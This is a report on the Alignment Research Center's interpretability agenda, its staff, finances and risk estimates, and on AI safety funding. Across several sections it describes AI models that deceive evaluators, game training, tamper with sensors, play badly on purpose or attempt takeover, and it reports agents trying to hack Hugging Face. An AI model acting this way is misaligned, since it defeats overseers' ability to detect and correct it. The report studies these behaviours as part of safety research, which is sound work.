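The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has published *AlgZoo*, a set of small trained networks, as a challenge to anyone who hopes to understand networks completely. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and perform simple algorithmic tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. Some are transformers and others are recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters and failed.

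A language model with 4 billion parameters is about ten million times larger than the 432-parameter network. *AlgZoo* suggests that researchers probably need to find networks with a few hundred parameters easy to understand before they can fully understand models with billions. The 432-parameter network is difficult because of the structure it acquired in training. Size is a less useful measure of difficulty, since ARC's cumulant method handles networks with hundreds of thousands of random weights.

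Gross and colleagues proved accuracy guarantees for networks with about 8,300 weights, but the task had an unusually simple solution, and even there the shorter proofs guaranteed much lower accuracy. A valid guarantee of 61% can still leave a great deal unexplained.

### Objections to ARC's agenda

The results for random networks do not show whether anyone can find the explanations for trained ones, because random networks have no learned structure to explain. For trained networks, ARC conjectures that an algorithm that runs alongside training can build the explanation within the same limits on time and memory. If this takes as long as training, the total computation doubles, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe. A developer building on a model from two years ago might have to train a new one from scratch, since nobody would have recorded the explanation during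 the original training.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a rough idea of what the record might contain. The board-game program AlphaZero learned from games against itself, so the rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed are enough to reproduce it. This description is very short, but reproducing the program from it takes a great deal of computation. A series of longer programs that run faster might capture the structure in a more usable form. However, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure to find good toy examples would be "a huge red flag". Until there is at least one such example, the doubling of compute seems little more than a hope.

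Some facts may also have no short explanation. ARC relies on a no-coincidence principle, which holds that a sufficiently surprising pattern always has a reason that someone could state. A possible counterexample is the Hadamard conjecture, which claims that for every size divisible by four, there is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians generally expect the conjecture to be true, but ARC researchers looked for a simple heuristic argument for it and did not find one. ARC can reply that the conjecture is false or that the argument is still undiscovered. Either reply could be right, but having both available makes the principle difficult to refute.

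Language models raise a further problem because they learn facts about the world. A model completes "Barack" with "Obama" because the names appeared together in its training data, and nothing in the weights explains why the man had that name. Some such facts have to be taken as given in any explanation of the model. But if "the model behaves well when asked to" can also be taken as given, the explanation may miss the deception that ARC wants to detect. In 2025 ARC had no clear way to decide which facts could be taken as given.

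ARC's current answer is to separate the model from the data. It now aims to explain everything that happens in a purely computational system, including why a chess program wins less often after losing its queen. It can take facts about the outside world from observation, such as how often people ask homework questions, because nothing has shaped those facts to fool evaluators in the way gradient descent may have shaped the model. ARC would look for the simplest facts about the data that imply the model's behaviour. "The model always behaves well" would be a poor candidate, since it is about as complicated as the model itself. This position is clearer than ARC's 2025 one, but it has not yet been tested on a trained language model. It also makes the computation harder to explain, since ARC can no longer dismiss an awkward fact about it as a regularity with no further explanation.

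Even a complete solution to the matching sampling principle may be too weak for estimating very rare catastrophes. If the chance of a catastrophe is one in a trillion, an estimator that only matched sampling, given the time needed for a million runs, would have a typical error of one in a billion, a thousand times larger than the probability itself. ARC expects to do much better where there is structure to exploit. For example, if a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, a sampler would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see one. Someone who knew about the conditions could estimate each probability separately, using about three million runs in total, and multiply the results. The rare-event results for random MLPs also support ARC's expectation. But the multiplication is only valid if the conditions are independent, and they might not be in a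 model that is trying to deceive its evaluators.

It is unclear how much a good estimate would improve safety. *ARC's research agenda*, by a mathematician moving into AI safety, finds the programme's mathematics strong but the case for its safety benefits unclear. The author discloses having been rejected from ARC's track in a research training programme. To estimate the probability of a catastrophe, ARC needs a precise test for what counts as one. It could use a group of AI systems that examine each output at length, but a sufficiently clever model might fool them.

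ARC hopes to handle such cases with mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag an output that looks good for the wrong reasons. For example, a model guarding a diamond might normally produce a reassuring camera picture by protecting the diamond, but once produce it by tampering with the camera. A detector would have to flag the second case because the usual explanation for the picture no longer applies. According to the Alignment Research Center overview, nobody has turned this idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and work on it is mostly on hold while ARC tries to explain why models perform well.

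## Who does the theoretical work, and how have its staff, money and stated odds changed?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does this theoretical work, listed five full-time researchers and one person in operations on its website in September 2026. Its team seems to have been about the same size in 2024, though most of the researchers were different and its founder, Paul Christiano, was working for the US government.

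### ARC's staff since 2024

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, then set up ARC. A second ARC team, which evaluated models from the leading AI companies, became a separate non-profit called METR. ARC's theory team paused hiring in January 2024, and Christiano went into government the same year. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), by Christiano and Wiblin, Wiblin describes him as head of safety at the government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026. The agency began as the US AI Safety Institute and is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

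Jacob Hilton ran ARC in the meantime. Grantable, a commercial database of tax filings, lists Hilton as full-time president in 2024 and Christiano as an unpaid board member working 15 minutes a week. It also lists four other researchers and a member of technical staff. Of Hilton and those five, only Hilton and Victor Lecomte were still on ARC's full-time list in September 2026. The other three people on that list were Christiano, Wilson Wu and Mike Winer. The comparison is rough because US tax forms name only officers, board members and the best-paid employees, so ARC may have had more staff in 2024. The lists also don't show whether the people who left had lost confidence in the research.

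One of them, David Matolcsi, later wrote a series of posts about obstacles to the plans of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), and ARC publicized the series on its site. In another post there, someone who first interned at ARC in 2022 described progress in 2025 as the fastest they had seen. This is an insider's opinion, but it fits with the results on random networks that ARC published afterwards.

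Visitors and outside collaborators also do some of the research. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, an account of a two-week visit in late 2025, compares ARC to a university computer science lab, where people spend their days arguing about combinatorics at a whiteboard. By then ARC was hiring again and looking for computer scientists, mathematicians and theoretical physicists. It usually brought candidates in for ten weeks of research and offered them a permanent job if both sides were happy. Winer, who invited the author, was a physics postdoc at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton with an ARC affiliation, and had joined ARC full-time by the following September.

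Christiano returned to the Alignment Research Center gradually. By May 2026 it was crediting him as a collaborator on its research, and by 22 July his personal website listed him as executive director. His announcement, *Returning to ARC*, mentions a model trying to hack into Hugging Face, a reference to an attack by OpenAI's agents that July, so he published it no earlier than the middle of the month. Hilton stayed on as vice-president of research.

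Christiano expected ARC to grow quickly. He advertised for a chief of staff and an "automation lead", an engineer who would get AI systems to do more of ARC's technical work. He also promised another hiring round for researchers within a few months. ARC's staff list in September, about two months later, didn't yet show much growth.

He also advises CAISI one day a week. In September he joined the board and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, and he is a non-voting observer on the company's board. In his government role he stays out of model evaluations and anything to do with OpenAI. In November he gave three public lectures in Toronto on the risk of an AI takeover. Wiblin still calls ARC his primary role.

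### What ARC earned and spent

The table uses Grantable's figures for 2021, 2023 and 2024, and those of Intellispect, a similar database, for 2022. Neither database is as reliable as the original filings, but the numbers are consistent with each other, since income minus spending roughly matches the change in assets.

| Year | Income | Spending | Assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $0.5 million | $0.2 million | $0.3 million |
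| 2022 | $4.5 million | $1.4 million | not given |
| 2023 | $10.0 million | $6.3 million | $7.4 million |
| 2024 | $5.2 million | $9.1 million | $3.7 million |

ARC's reported income halved in 2024, but the 2023 figures include at least part of the evaluations team. Lucidodata's *Alignment Research Center* reproduces the 2023 pay list, which includes Elizabeth Barnes and Hjalmar Wijk, both members of that team. ARC also drew heavily on its reserves in 2024 because it made a single grant of $4.5 million to another organization. Excluding that grant, it spent about $4.6 million, some $700,000 less than its income.

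Grantable doesn't name the grant's recipient. METR is a plausible guess, because ARC may have been passing on money that donors had meant for evaluations. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* puts METR's 2024 income at $13.6 million, about 2.6 times ARC's. If the grant went to METR, it may account for as much as a third of that income, which would affect any comparison between the two organizations.

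The seven paid people in ARC's 2024 filing earned about $1.3 million in total. Hilton earned $328,000, and the other researchers earned between $137,000 and $239,000. The remaining ordinary spending, more than $3 million, could have gone to visitors, other employees, office space or outside projects.

Most of ARC's donors are also unknown. Another database, Granted's *Alignment Research Center*, lists grants of $265,000 in 2022 and $1.3 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The two grants were about 11% of ARC's income in those years. The database draws on private foundations' filings, so it would miss gifts from individuals and many other kinds of donor.

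Grantable's record of ARC's finances stops at 2024. At that year's rate of ordinary spending, ARC's remaining $3.7 million would have lasted about ten months. ARC was still hiring in December 2025, so it had probably raised more money by then, but the figures don't show how much or from whom.

The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy leads another theoretical programme, learning-theoretic alignment. She and her group, CoRAL, are trying to develop a mathematical theory of agents that learn, which they hope to use to prove that an AI system will do what its user wants. They start from agents in general, whereas ARC starts from the weights of a particular network. ALTER, the Israeli non-profit that pays Kosoy's salary, reported in mid-2026 that CoRAL had funding until about the end of 2027. The money comes from two British government bodies, the AI Security Institute and the Advanced Research and Invention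 Agency (ARIA), and from the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy. ALTER doesn't give the amounts or the size of the team.

### Christiano's argument for a backup plan

Christiano's case for ARC starts from how companies train AI systems today. They reward a model for completing tasks and penalize the bad behaviour they catch. He worries that a capable model will learn to avoid being caught, and that a more capable one will learn that the surest way to avoid penalties is to stop people from noticing or correcting the problem.

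Christiano sorts most current alignment research into three kinds. Some researchers adjust training so that good behaviour is more likely to carry over to new situations, some build monitoring and controls so that an attempted takeover would fail, and others try to detect misaligned models. He supports all of this work, but he thinks the methods could fail together. If very capable models end up gaming their training whatever the details, every adjustment to training fails at once. Monitoring fails when people can't recognize malicious behaviour even after someone points it out. Detection is useful for raising the alarm, but developers may then have no good way to fix what they find.

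In that case current methods would only provide extra time, probably months or years rather than decades. Christiano thinks even dramatic evidence of danger would probably not delay uncontrollable AI by four years. He wants people to do some of the difficult thinking beforehand, because researchers would be busy with emergencies during the delay and AI systems might still produce superficial work on conceptual questions. He doesn't rule out help from AI. Patel (2026), introducing his interview *Paul Christiano*, summarizes the hope as AI systems working out how to control superintelligence while rapidly improving themselves.

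ARC's method should still work if models learn to game their training. In ordinary training, a deceptive model can get a perfect score by imitating an honest one. ARC's estimates could still give the two models different scores, because the estimates are meant to cover situations that developers can't stage.

When a commenter asked what this would mean for a chess program, Christiano said that a good explanation should predict how often the program wins from a given position, using less computation than playing the games. If the program sometimes played badly on purpose, its predicted chance of winning would drop in those games, even though nothing in the explanation would label it as not trying. Similarly, one could estimate the chance that an investigation would find something terrible, and that estimate should jump when a model begins a takeover attempt. Christiano admits that this would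 miss a takeover so thorough that an investigation found nothing.

### What each estimate depends on

Christiano has given many probabilities since his return, and they rest on different assumptions.

| Estimate | When he gave it | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 20–30% that existing methods break down | Return to ARC | Counts only breakdowns before broadly superhuman AI |
| Below 50% that explanations are tractable to find | Return to ARC | No stated deadline |
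| About 10% that ARC reaches its most ambitious goals | Return to ARC | Must happen before AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete |
| Takeover risk falls from, for example, 20% to 19.6% | Return to ARC | Counts ARC's work over the next few years, including its smaller benefits |
| 4% risk of losing control within a year, 15% within three | September 2026 | Allows for everything, including how people respond |
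| About one in three for superintelligence within a year | November 2026 | Development doesn't slow down |
| About 50% for an AI takeover | November 2026 | Developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can |

Christiano's first estimate, 20–30%, is the chance of a breakdown, by which he means that developers can no longer get competitive work out of an AI system without it taking over. A breakdown need not lead to a takeover, because researchers might find new methods in time, or countries and companies might agree not to build systems they can't control. A takeover could also happen without a breakdown if developers use adequate methods badly. He says it is partly a coincidence that his overall probability of an AI takeover is also close to 20–30%.

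The 10% figure is much lower than "less than 50-50" because it covers more than finding explanations. ARC would also have to extend its methods to models trained on real-world data and produce estimates that answer questions that sampling can't answer, all before the deadline.

The fall from 20% to 19.6% is 0.4 percentage points, or 2% of the risk. If the benefit came only from the 10% chance of full success, success would have to remove a fifth of the risk, since 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. That doesn't seem too much to expect of a method that Christiano thinks would cut the risk "by a lot". But if someone put ARC's chances at 1% and agreed with everything else, the risk would fall only from 20% to 19.96%. Christiano defends the gamble by imagining many projects of similar size and promise. Most would fail, but the few that succeeded would greatly reduce the risk.

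He also says that if ARC is going to fail, there is a significant chance it will find out within 6 to 12 months, by early to mid-2027. This makes funding ARC more attractive to donors, who might pay for about a year of work instead of an open-ended programme. But it isn't clear what would count as failure. Christiano says that explaining the small networks in AlgZoo would be a huge milestone, and that ARC is prepared to drop any method that scales worse than training does. ARC says it will keep working on similar theoretical problems until it becomes more pessimistic about how tractable they are or grows enough to branch out. None of these statements specifies a result that would end the programme by a particular date.

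Christiano now thinks much less time is available. In a 2023 interview with Patel, titled *Paul Christiano*, he gave very advanced AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030 and 40% by 2040. He was already working on what the programme notes call a new proof system for explaining models. In November 2026 he put the chance at one in three within a year, though the two interviews may have defined such AI differently. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) quotes him as saying that progress has been far faster than he anticipated. He mentions AI systems' performance on maths and computer science research, and data suggesting that the pace of AI progress had roughly doubled in 6 to 12 months.

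It is harder to tell whether his estimate of the danger rose during the autumn. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), published on 9 September, he put the risk of losing control at 4% over the next year. In November he told Patel that the figure for the next year looked more like 10% than 1%. The two statements are consistent with an unchanged estimate, because 10% is two and a half times 4%, while 4% is four times 1%.

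Shorter timelines leave ARC less time to finish, but AI systems can also do more of the research. In October, Christiano told reporters that ARC's chance of success was closer to 10% than to 50%, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*. This estimate is too vague to show which effect he thinks is larger. He also doubted that he would be doing any relevant research in five to ten years unless politics slowed AI down.

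### Is this work undervalued?

Christiano says he feels the safety community undervalues this type of work. He doesn't compare budgets or headcounts, so the claim depends on his estimates, which are very different from other people's.

Some researchers think current methods will probably be enough. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He expects developers to have many chances to fail and learn, since no single new model is likely to give anyone a decisive advantage. Jan Leike, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, also expects safeguards to improve step by step along with the models. David Dalrymple, a programme director at ARIA, lowered his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. On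 views like these, a backup plan with a one-in-ten chance of working isn't worth much. All three men gave their views before the Hugging Face attack, which Christiano regards as an early, small-scale example of what he fears.

A commenter on Christiano's announcement thinks he is too optimistic about existing methods. They say that most alignment work consists of building training environments loosely associated with good behaviour, and that no technique in use today has a real chance of scaling to superintelligence. If so, the case for having some backup would be stronger, but ARC's approach would be no more likely to succeed.

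Christiano himself raises an objection that seems more serious for a donor. He believes developers could push existing methods much harder than they do now, and he calls this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC. If disaster is most likely to come from a company using adequate methods carelessly, a talented researcher might do more good by improving how those methods are used. ARC's work matters most in the 20–30% of cases where even careful use would fail.

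Other commenters doubt that a perfect explanation would solve the problem. One argues that alignment is a relationship between a system, the people it serves and the circumstances, so you can't determine it from the model's computation. For example, to judge whether an employee followed a manager's wishes, you would need to know what the manager wanted and whether the manager was mistaken. Christiano told someone with a similar worry that he has some ideas, still far from complete, about how to refer to facts in the outside world that nobody can define precisely. Another commenter points out that a compact explanation of how a model does something could help people build more capable models cheaply, which would offset some of the safety benefit.

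There was also the opposite complaint, that the field was wrong to largely give up on ambitious interpretability. Christiano replied that he likes that work too, though he thinks ARC has the most promising approach to it. He said both are extremely hard and that he understands why people are trying something more pragmatic.

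## What have philanthropic funders asked for and paid for?

In 2025, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety research publicly asked for better ways to estimate rare failures from a network's internals. Its giving has grown several-fold since 2024, and some of the new money has gone to theoretical research. None of the largest grants it has described is specifically for proofs or mechanistic estimates.

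### What Open Philanthropy asked for

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from the foundation Good Ventures. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) publicly invited proposals for technical AI safety research in 21 areas. The funder expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months, and had substantially more available if the applications were good enough. Grants would typically be between $50,000 and $5 million, and could cover anything from computing costs to a new research organization. Researchers had until 15 April 2025 to send a 300-word summary of their idea, although the funder accepted some late ones until July. The call was partly an experiment to gauge demand for this kind of funding.

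Open Philanthropy starred eight research areas it was especially eager to fund, put a dagger beside three for which it would have a high bar, and left the other ten unmarked. It advised anyone choosing between areas to avoid those with daggers. It acknowledged that the list favoured subjects its evaluators knew well, and said it was not a list of the most important research. An area could therefore lack a star simply because nobody on the staff knew the subject.

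Six of the starred areas involve provoking, detecting or preventing misbehaviour, for example by planting a hidden flaw in a model and checking whether safety training removes it. The other two depend more on looking inside the network. One belongs to a group of seven areas on model transparency, and the other to a pair the funder called "trust from first principles".

| Research area | Group | Marking | What the funder wanted |
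|---|---|---|---|
| Applications of white-box techniques | Model transparency | Star | Practical uses of a model's internals |
| Activation monitoring | Model transparency | None | Detectors that spot bad behaviour from activations |
| Finding feature representations | Model transparency | None | Ways to find features, especially alternatives to sparse autoencoders |
| Toy models for interpretability | Model transparency | None | Small networks that shed light on large ones |
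| Externalizing reasoning | Model transparency | None | Small models that do more of their reasoning in readable text |
| Interpretability benchmarks | Model transparency | None | Standard tasks for comparing methods |
| More transparent architectures | Model transparency | Dagger | Language models designed to be easier to understand |
| White-box estimation of rare misbehaviour | Trust from first principles | Star | Probabilities of outputs too rare for random sampling |
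| Theoretical study of inductive biases | Trust from first principles | None | Theories of what networks learn and how they generalize |

The second group's name comes from a comparison with nuclear power plants and rockets, which people trust because engineers have tested theories of how they work. Open Philanthropy hoped for similar benefits without anyone having to understand every detail of a particular model. ARC takes a similar view, since it is willing to use explanations that only an algorithm can read.

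"White-box" methods use a model's internals, while "black-box" methods use only its inputs and outputs. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the detailed guide to its call for proposals, required any proposal on white-box applications to include a comparison with the strongest black-box methods. Partial understanding was acceptable if it helped with a real task. Open Philanthropy expected many of the goals in this area to be out of reach because current interpretability techniques were not faithful enough to what the model computes, and it was willing to fund research into why these techniques fail.

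### Rare failures, proof lengths and transparent designs

Open Philanthropy called white-box estimation of rare misbehaviour a favourite topic "for researchers with strong theoretical backgrounds", a condition it didn't attach to any other starred area. It wanted researchers to follow up Wu and Hilton's work, for example by finding new methods for their benchmarks. It was particularly worried about behaviour that is rare before a model's release but becomes common afterwards because the model is used in different situations.

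The funder was more excited about activation extrapolation than about better importance sampling, even though importance sampling had performed better in Wu and Hilton's experiment. It knew of this result, which its guide cites elsewhere as a case of a black-box method beating a white-box one. Its reason, which Wu and Hilton also give, was that a search can't find every trigger. It also preferred test cases in which researchers could run enough samples to learn the true probability and check their estimates against it. This is the clearest request for mechanistic estimates in the call.

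Proofs were less prominent. In one item under toy models, an area with no mark, Open Philanthropy invited tests of a hypothesis from Gross and colleagues that a more detailed understanding of a network allows a shorter proof about its behaviour. Applicants would first have to work out how some new small networks function. Open Philanthropy suggested, for example, networks that imitate logic circuits or update probabilities as they read a sequence. It was concerned that researchers might have drawn too many lessons from the modular-addition network and its close relatives.

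Such a test would be useful because the original evidence came from a single simple task. If the relationship also held in networks with messier internals, proof length would be a more credible measure of how well someone understands a network. But this is a limited use of proofs, because the funder asked for evidence about interpretability, not a guarantee about any model that people use.

Another option is to design networks that are easier to explain, which could also make it easier to prove things about them. Open Philanthropy marked this area with a dagger because the subject had "exerted an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability". It added that its staff might not be able to tell useful proposals from misguided ones, which is a limitation of the funder and little evidence against the research. It gave the same two reasons for the dagger on conceptual work about AI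 risk.

Applicants who went ahead anyway had to aim to eventually produce a language model at least as capable as Pythia-70m, a small model with about 70 million parameters. They also had to check that their design was easier to interpret than existing ones. Translating part of a network into English wouldn't be enough to show this, because English can also describe matrix multiplication, as Open Philanthropy pointed out. Pythia-70m has more than 8,000 times as many weights as the networks in the compact-proofs experiment, so a design simple enough for current proof methods would have had difficulty meeting the capability requirement.

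### Experiments where possible

In its research area on inductive biases, the tendencies that lead training to one solution when many would fit the data, Open Philanthropy said it thought researchers should use thorough experiments instead of mathematics wherever possible to answer questions about today's language models. It made an exception for questions that experiments alone can't answer, such as those that require an exhaustive search through possible inputs or outputs. It expected theory to become more necessary as AI improves, partly because there will be even more inputs and outputs to search and partly because people may have reason to distrust what AI systems produce.

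Rigorous interpretability falls largely within this exception, since its main purpose is to assess failures that nobody can find by testing. The preference for experiments still constrains theorists. Under this heading, their work could not rely heavily on assumptions that fail in realistic settings. The funder also wanted them to test their theories regularly, starting with toy models and moving to real language models as early as possible. A project on networks with random weights would have needed a convincing plan for moving on to trained ones.

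The funder was also interested in the gap between how well networks perform and the worst-case guarantees of learning theory, most of which are far too pessimistic. It told applicants to take account of the no free lunch theorem, which implies that no learning method does better than all others across every possible problem. A theory of why neural networks succeed therefore has to identify something special about real-world data.

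Theory is also slow. In the original version of *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), Open Philanthropy acknowledged that fundamental research often takes many years or even decades to produce anything useful, but thought there might be enough time anyway. Many current safety techniques only work if AI systems can't completely outsmart people, so the funder wanted to support methods that might still work once they can. Christiano makes much the same argument for ARC.

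### What the call led to

Open Philanthropy planned to spend the $40 million across all 21 areas. It doesn't seem to have published the total it granted or a breakdown by area, so it is unclear how much went to estimating rare failures or testing proof lengths. It starred areas where it was eager for good proposals, but it may not have received any.

Coefficient Giving's overall grantmaking is easier to track, although the totals cover different things. MATS, a research training programme, offers fellowships with the funder's technical AI safety team, and MATS's *Coefficient Giving* puts that team's 2025 grants at more than $150 million. The funder's own *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives a 2025 total of $351 million, which also includes security and efforts to bring more people into the field. A rough public estimate, made by adding up the 2025 grants listed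 under two of the funder's funds, is about $400 million. It excludes any unpublished grants, and some of the listed grants may have had other purposes.

| Amount | Year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| About $40 million | 2025 | Planned spending on the call, in all 21 areas |
| No total found | 2025 | Grants awarded through the call |
| Over $150 million | 2025 | All grants from the technical AI safety team |
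| $351 million | 2025 | Commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building |
| About $400 million | 2025 | Rough estimate from published grants |
| Over $1 billion | 2026 | Expected commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building |

If the funder awarded the amount it had planned, the call would account for about 11% of the $351 million. The rest would have reached researchers by other routes, including renewals of earlier grants.

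Some individual grants come closer to rigorous interpretability. Good Ventures' *Timaeus* (2025) lists a total of $1,557,000, awarded in January 2025, for the running costs of Timaeus, a research group that works on singular learning theory. This is a mathematical theory of models in which many different settings of the weights can produce the same behaviour. The group hoped to use it to explain how training data and network design affect what a model does in new situations. The date suggests this money didn't come from the call.

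A group led by Atticus Geiger received $737,000 over two years for interpretability research, teaching materials and a mentorship programme, according to Open Philanthropy's *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group*. The grant was for interpretability in general, though some of the research may have been rigorous in the sense used here.

Open Philanthropy gave ARC $1.25 million over two years in general support, after an earlier grant in March 2022. This is probably the grant of about $1.3 million that a tax-filing database lists under 2023. If so, it would have run out by about 2025. It is unclear whether Open Philanthropy renewed it. ARC could spend the money on any of its work, including model evaluations, so the grant may not have gone entirely to theory.

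The Timaeus grant was about 0.4% of the $351 million the funder committed in 2025. Timaeus is a theory group, but it mostly studies how networks learn, so a strict count of grants for proofs or mechanistic estimates might exclude it. No 2025 grant would then clearly qualify, although the call may have produced some that do.

### The $160 million grant

In July 2026, the new non-profit Resolution announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Pirate Wires reported in *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) that the funder's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". The grant is four times the planned budget of the 2025 call and about a hundred times the grants to Timaeus.

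Geoffrey Irving leads Resolution, originally called Sequent. He was chief scientist at the British government's AI Security Institute and before that worked at Google Brain, OpenAI and DeepMind. *Resolution (fka Sequent)* lists other founders from the institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, including Daniel Murfet, who gave up a tenured university post to apply singular learning theory to alignment. Resolution merged with Timaeus and was approaching 30 staff within a couple of months, according to *Open Thread 445* on Astral Codex Ten, a blog that carried one of Resolution's job advertisements.

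Resolution wants to combine deep theory with AI systems that automate much of the research, which it argues takes a large organization with a lot of computing power. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* appeals both to theorists who think alignment research has to move quickly and to experimentalists who think it needs more rigour. Resolution expects to need further funding for computing, staff or both. Its emphasis on automation may also answer the funder's worry that fundamental research takes too long.

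It is hard to tell how much of this is rigorous interpretability. Coefficient Giving describes Resolution's field as "rigorous alignment research", which is a wider category. It could include, for instance, a proof that a training method rewards honest answers under certain conditions, which need not explain any trained network. Singular learning theory is closer to interpretability because it tries to connect a network's structure with how it learned, but it is still far from providing a guarantee about a particular model.

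In 2025 Open Philanthropy marked "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence" with a dagger, partly because such proposals had failed to make clear progress and it doubted its ability to recognize the good ones. A year later it made its largest AI safety grant to an organization that wants to align superintelligence. The funder may not have changed its mind, since Irving and his colleagues already had long research records, which makes their plans easier to judge than a stranger's, and parts of their programme had existed for years. The grant does suggest that a dagger was mainly a warning to people applying through an open call.

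Mathematicians may also benefit from the funder's growth. Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million for an institute that Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medalist, is setting up to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. The decision came 12 days after the first conversation. Proof-based interpretability would be a natural subject for them, though AI safety has many other mathematical problems.

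The grants to Resolution and Tsimerman's institute total $170 million, or at most 17% of the funder's expected commitments for 2026. Anywhere from none to all of that money may go to proofs and mechanistic estimates. The two grants show that the funder will pay for theory on a large scale, which was much less obvious in 2025.

Resolution's grant is larger than the amounts Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recommended for Redwood Research and Epoch AI combined. They recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood, which is known for work on AI control (methods of using AI systems safely even if the systems are trying to cause harm). They recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch, which collects data on AI progress. Coefficient Giving has been encouraging its grantees to ask for bigger computing budgets and higher salaries, so the grants differ partly because the organizations'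 research costs differ.

Researchers who work mostly on theory need much less money. ARC's ordinary spending in 2024 was about $4.6 million, so ten groups like it would cost about $46 million a year, less than 5% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. Such a small field might not be able to use more than a small share of the money.

### Looking for founders instead of applications

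Open calls have become less important to the funder. lukeprog (2025) wrote on its behalf in December, in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, that it and other funders weren't getting promising applications for most of the work they wanted. The gaps included policy advice in neglected countries and better model specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave.

*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from spring 2026, describes how the funder's staff look for an important gap, find someone to start an organization that would fill it, and help that person get started. They moved towards this approach as they came to expect powerful AI sooner. It takes far more staff time per dollar than judging applications, so they closed a request for proposals to free up time for it. They would have preferred to have enough staff to do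 both.

This was probably a different call from the one on technical research, which had closed on schedule in 2025. Longterm Wiki's saved copy of the funder's call for AI governance projects has a notice that the call closed on 25 January 2026. The technical team may well publish another call, since MATS says its fellows could help write a section of a future one. In September 2026 the funder, Coefficient Giving, launched *Project Tailwind* (2026), which invites people to start ambitious AI safety initiatives. It is better suited to someone who wants to run an organization than to a theorist who needs a salary and a few colleagues.

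The shortage of staff makes it hard to know why an organization has not received a grant. One commenter on the recruitment post, who sometimes evaluates grants for another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, was puzzled that money could go unspent when they could name five organizations that might each make good use of another $10 million. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving replied that good organizations can have funding gaps because they want a wider range of donors, have only recently found a use for more money, or are still waiting for a decision. In other cases, the grantmaker said, the extra spending would do some good but not enough to meet the funder's standard.

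Only the last reason is a judgement on the work, and it applies to additional funding rather than the whole programme. If ARC or a similar group has received no funding recently, any of these reasons could explain it, or the group may not have asked.

Coefficient Giving is spending faster mainly because it thinks transformative AI may arrive within the next few years and expects new donors to enter the field. It committed $352 million to AI safety in August 2026, slightly more than it did in all of 2025. Organizations need time to hire and plan, so it believes money now is worth more to them than money in two years.

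Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, links a possible $40 billion a year in new donations to the stock market listing of two AI companies. Coefficient Giving is more cautious about the amount and the timing. If the money arrives, funders may have more than existing safety groups can spend, and a slow theoretical programme would face less competition for it. But a funder that expects transformative AI within a few years has a reason to prefer work that produces results sooner. Coefficient Giving has set up a team to plan for that case, while its other teams hedge across different timelines.

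### Other philanthropic funders

Other funders spend less, but their spending is also growing. The figures below are rough public estimates of giving to AI safety as a whole, and some money may appear in more than one row.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
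| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nothing | $250 million |

Much of the 2026 column is guesswork. For example, Longview's figure is twice what it gave in the first half of the year, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund has announced only a range of $20–40 million.

Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, is the most relevant of these funders for academic theorists. It made 27 grants through a $10 million AI safety programme in 2025. Open Philanthropy advised anyone interested in estimating rare misbehaviour to look at Schmidt's call as well as its own. Schmidt's next call offered grants of up to $1 million, or from $1 million to more than $5 million, for projects lasting one to three years. According to *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*, a listing for applicants, the foundation wanted research to help people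 understand, predict and control the risks of the most advanced AI systems. Mechanistic estimates and well-designed experiments are both ways to predict such risks.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. His priorities include safety specifications for AI and ways of restricting it, such as speed limits, liability laws and off-switches. Theorists can apply, but rigorous interpretability isn't one of the main priorities. The sums in the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) include both money already paid and money that would be paid only if recipients met a matching requirement.

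Longview mainly advises wealthy donors, so its total reflects many people's decisions. The OpenAI Foundation says its work on AI resilience will cover biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. Model safety could include interpretability, but the other three areas have little to do with it.

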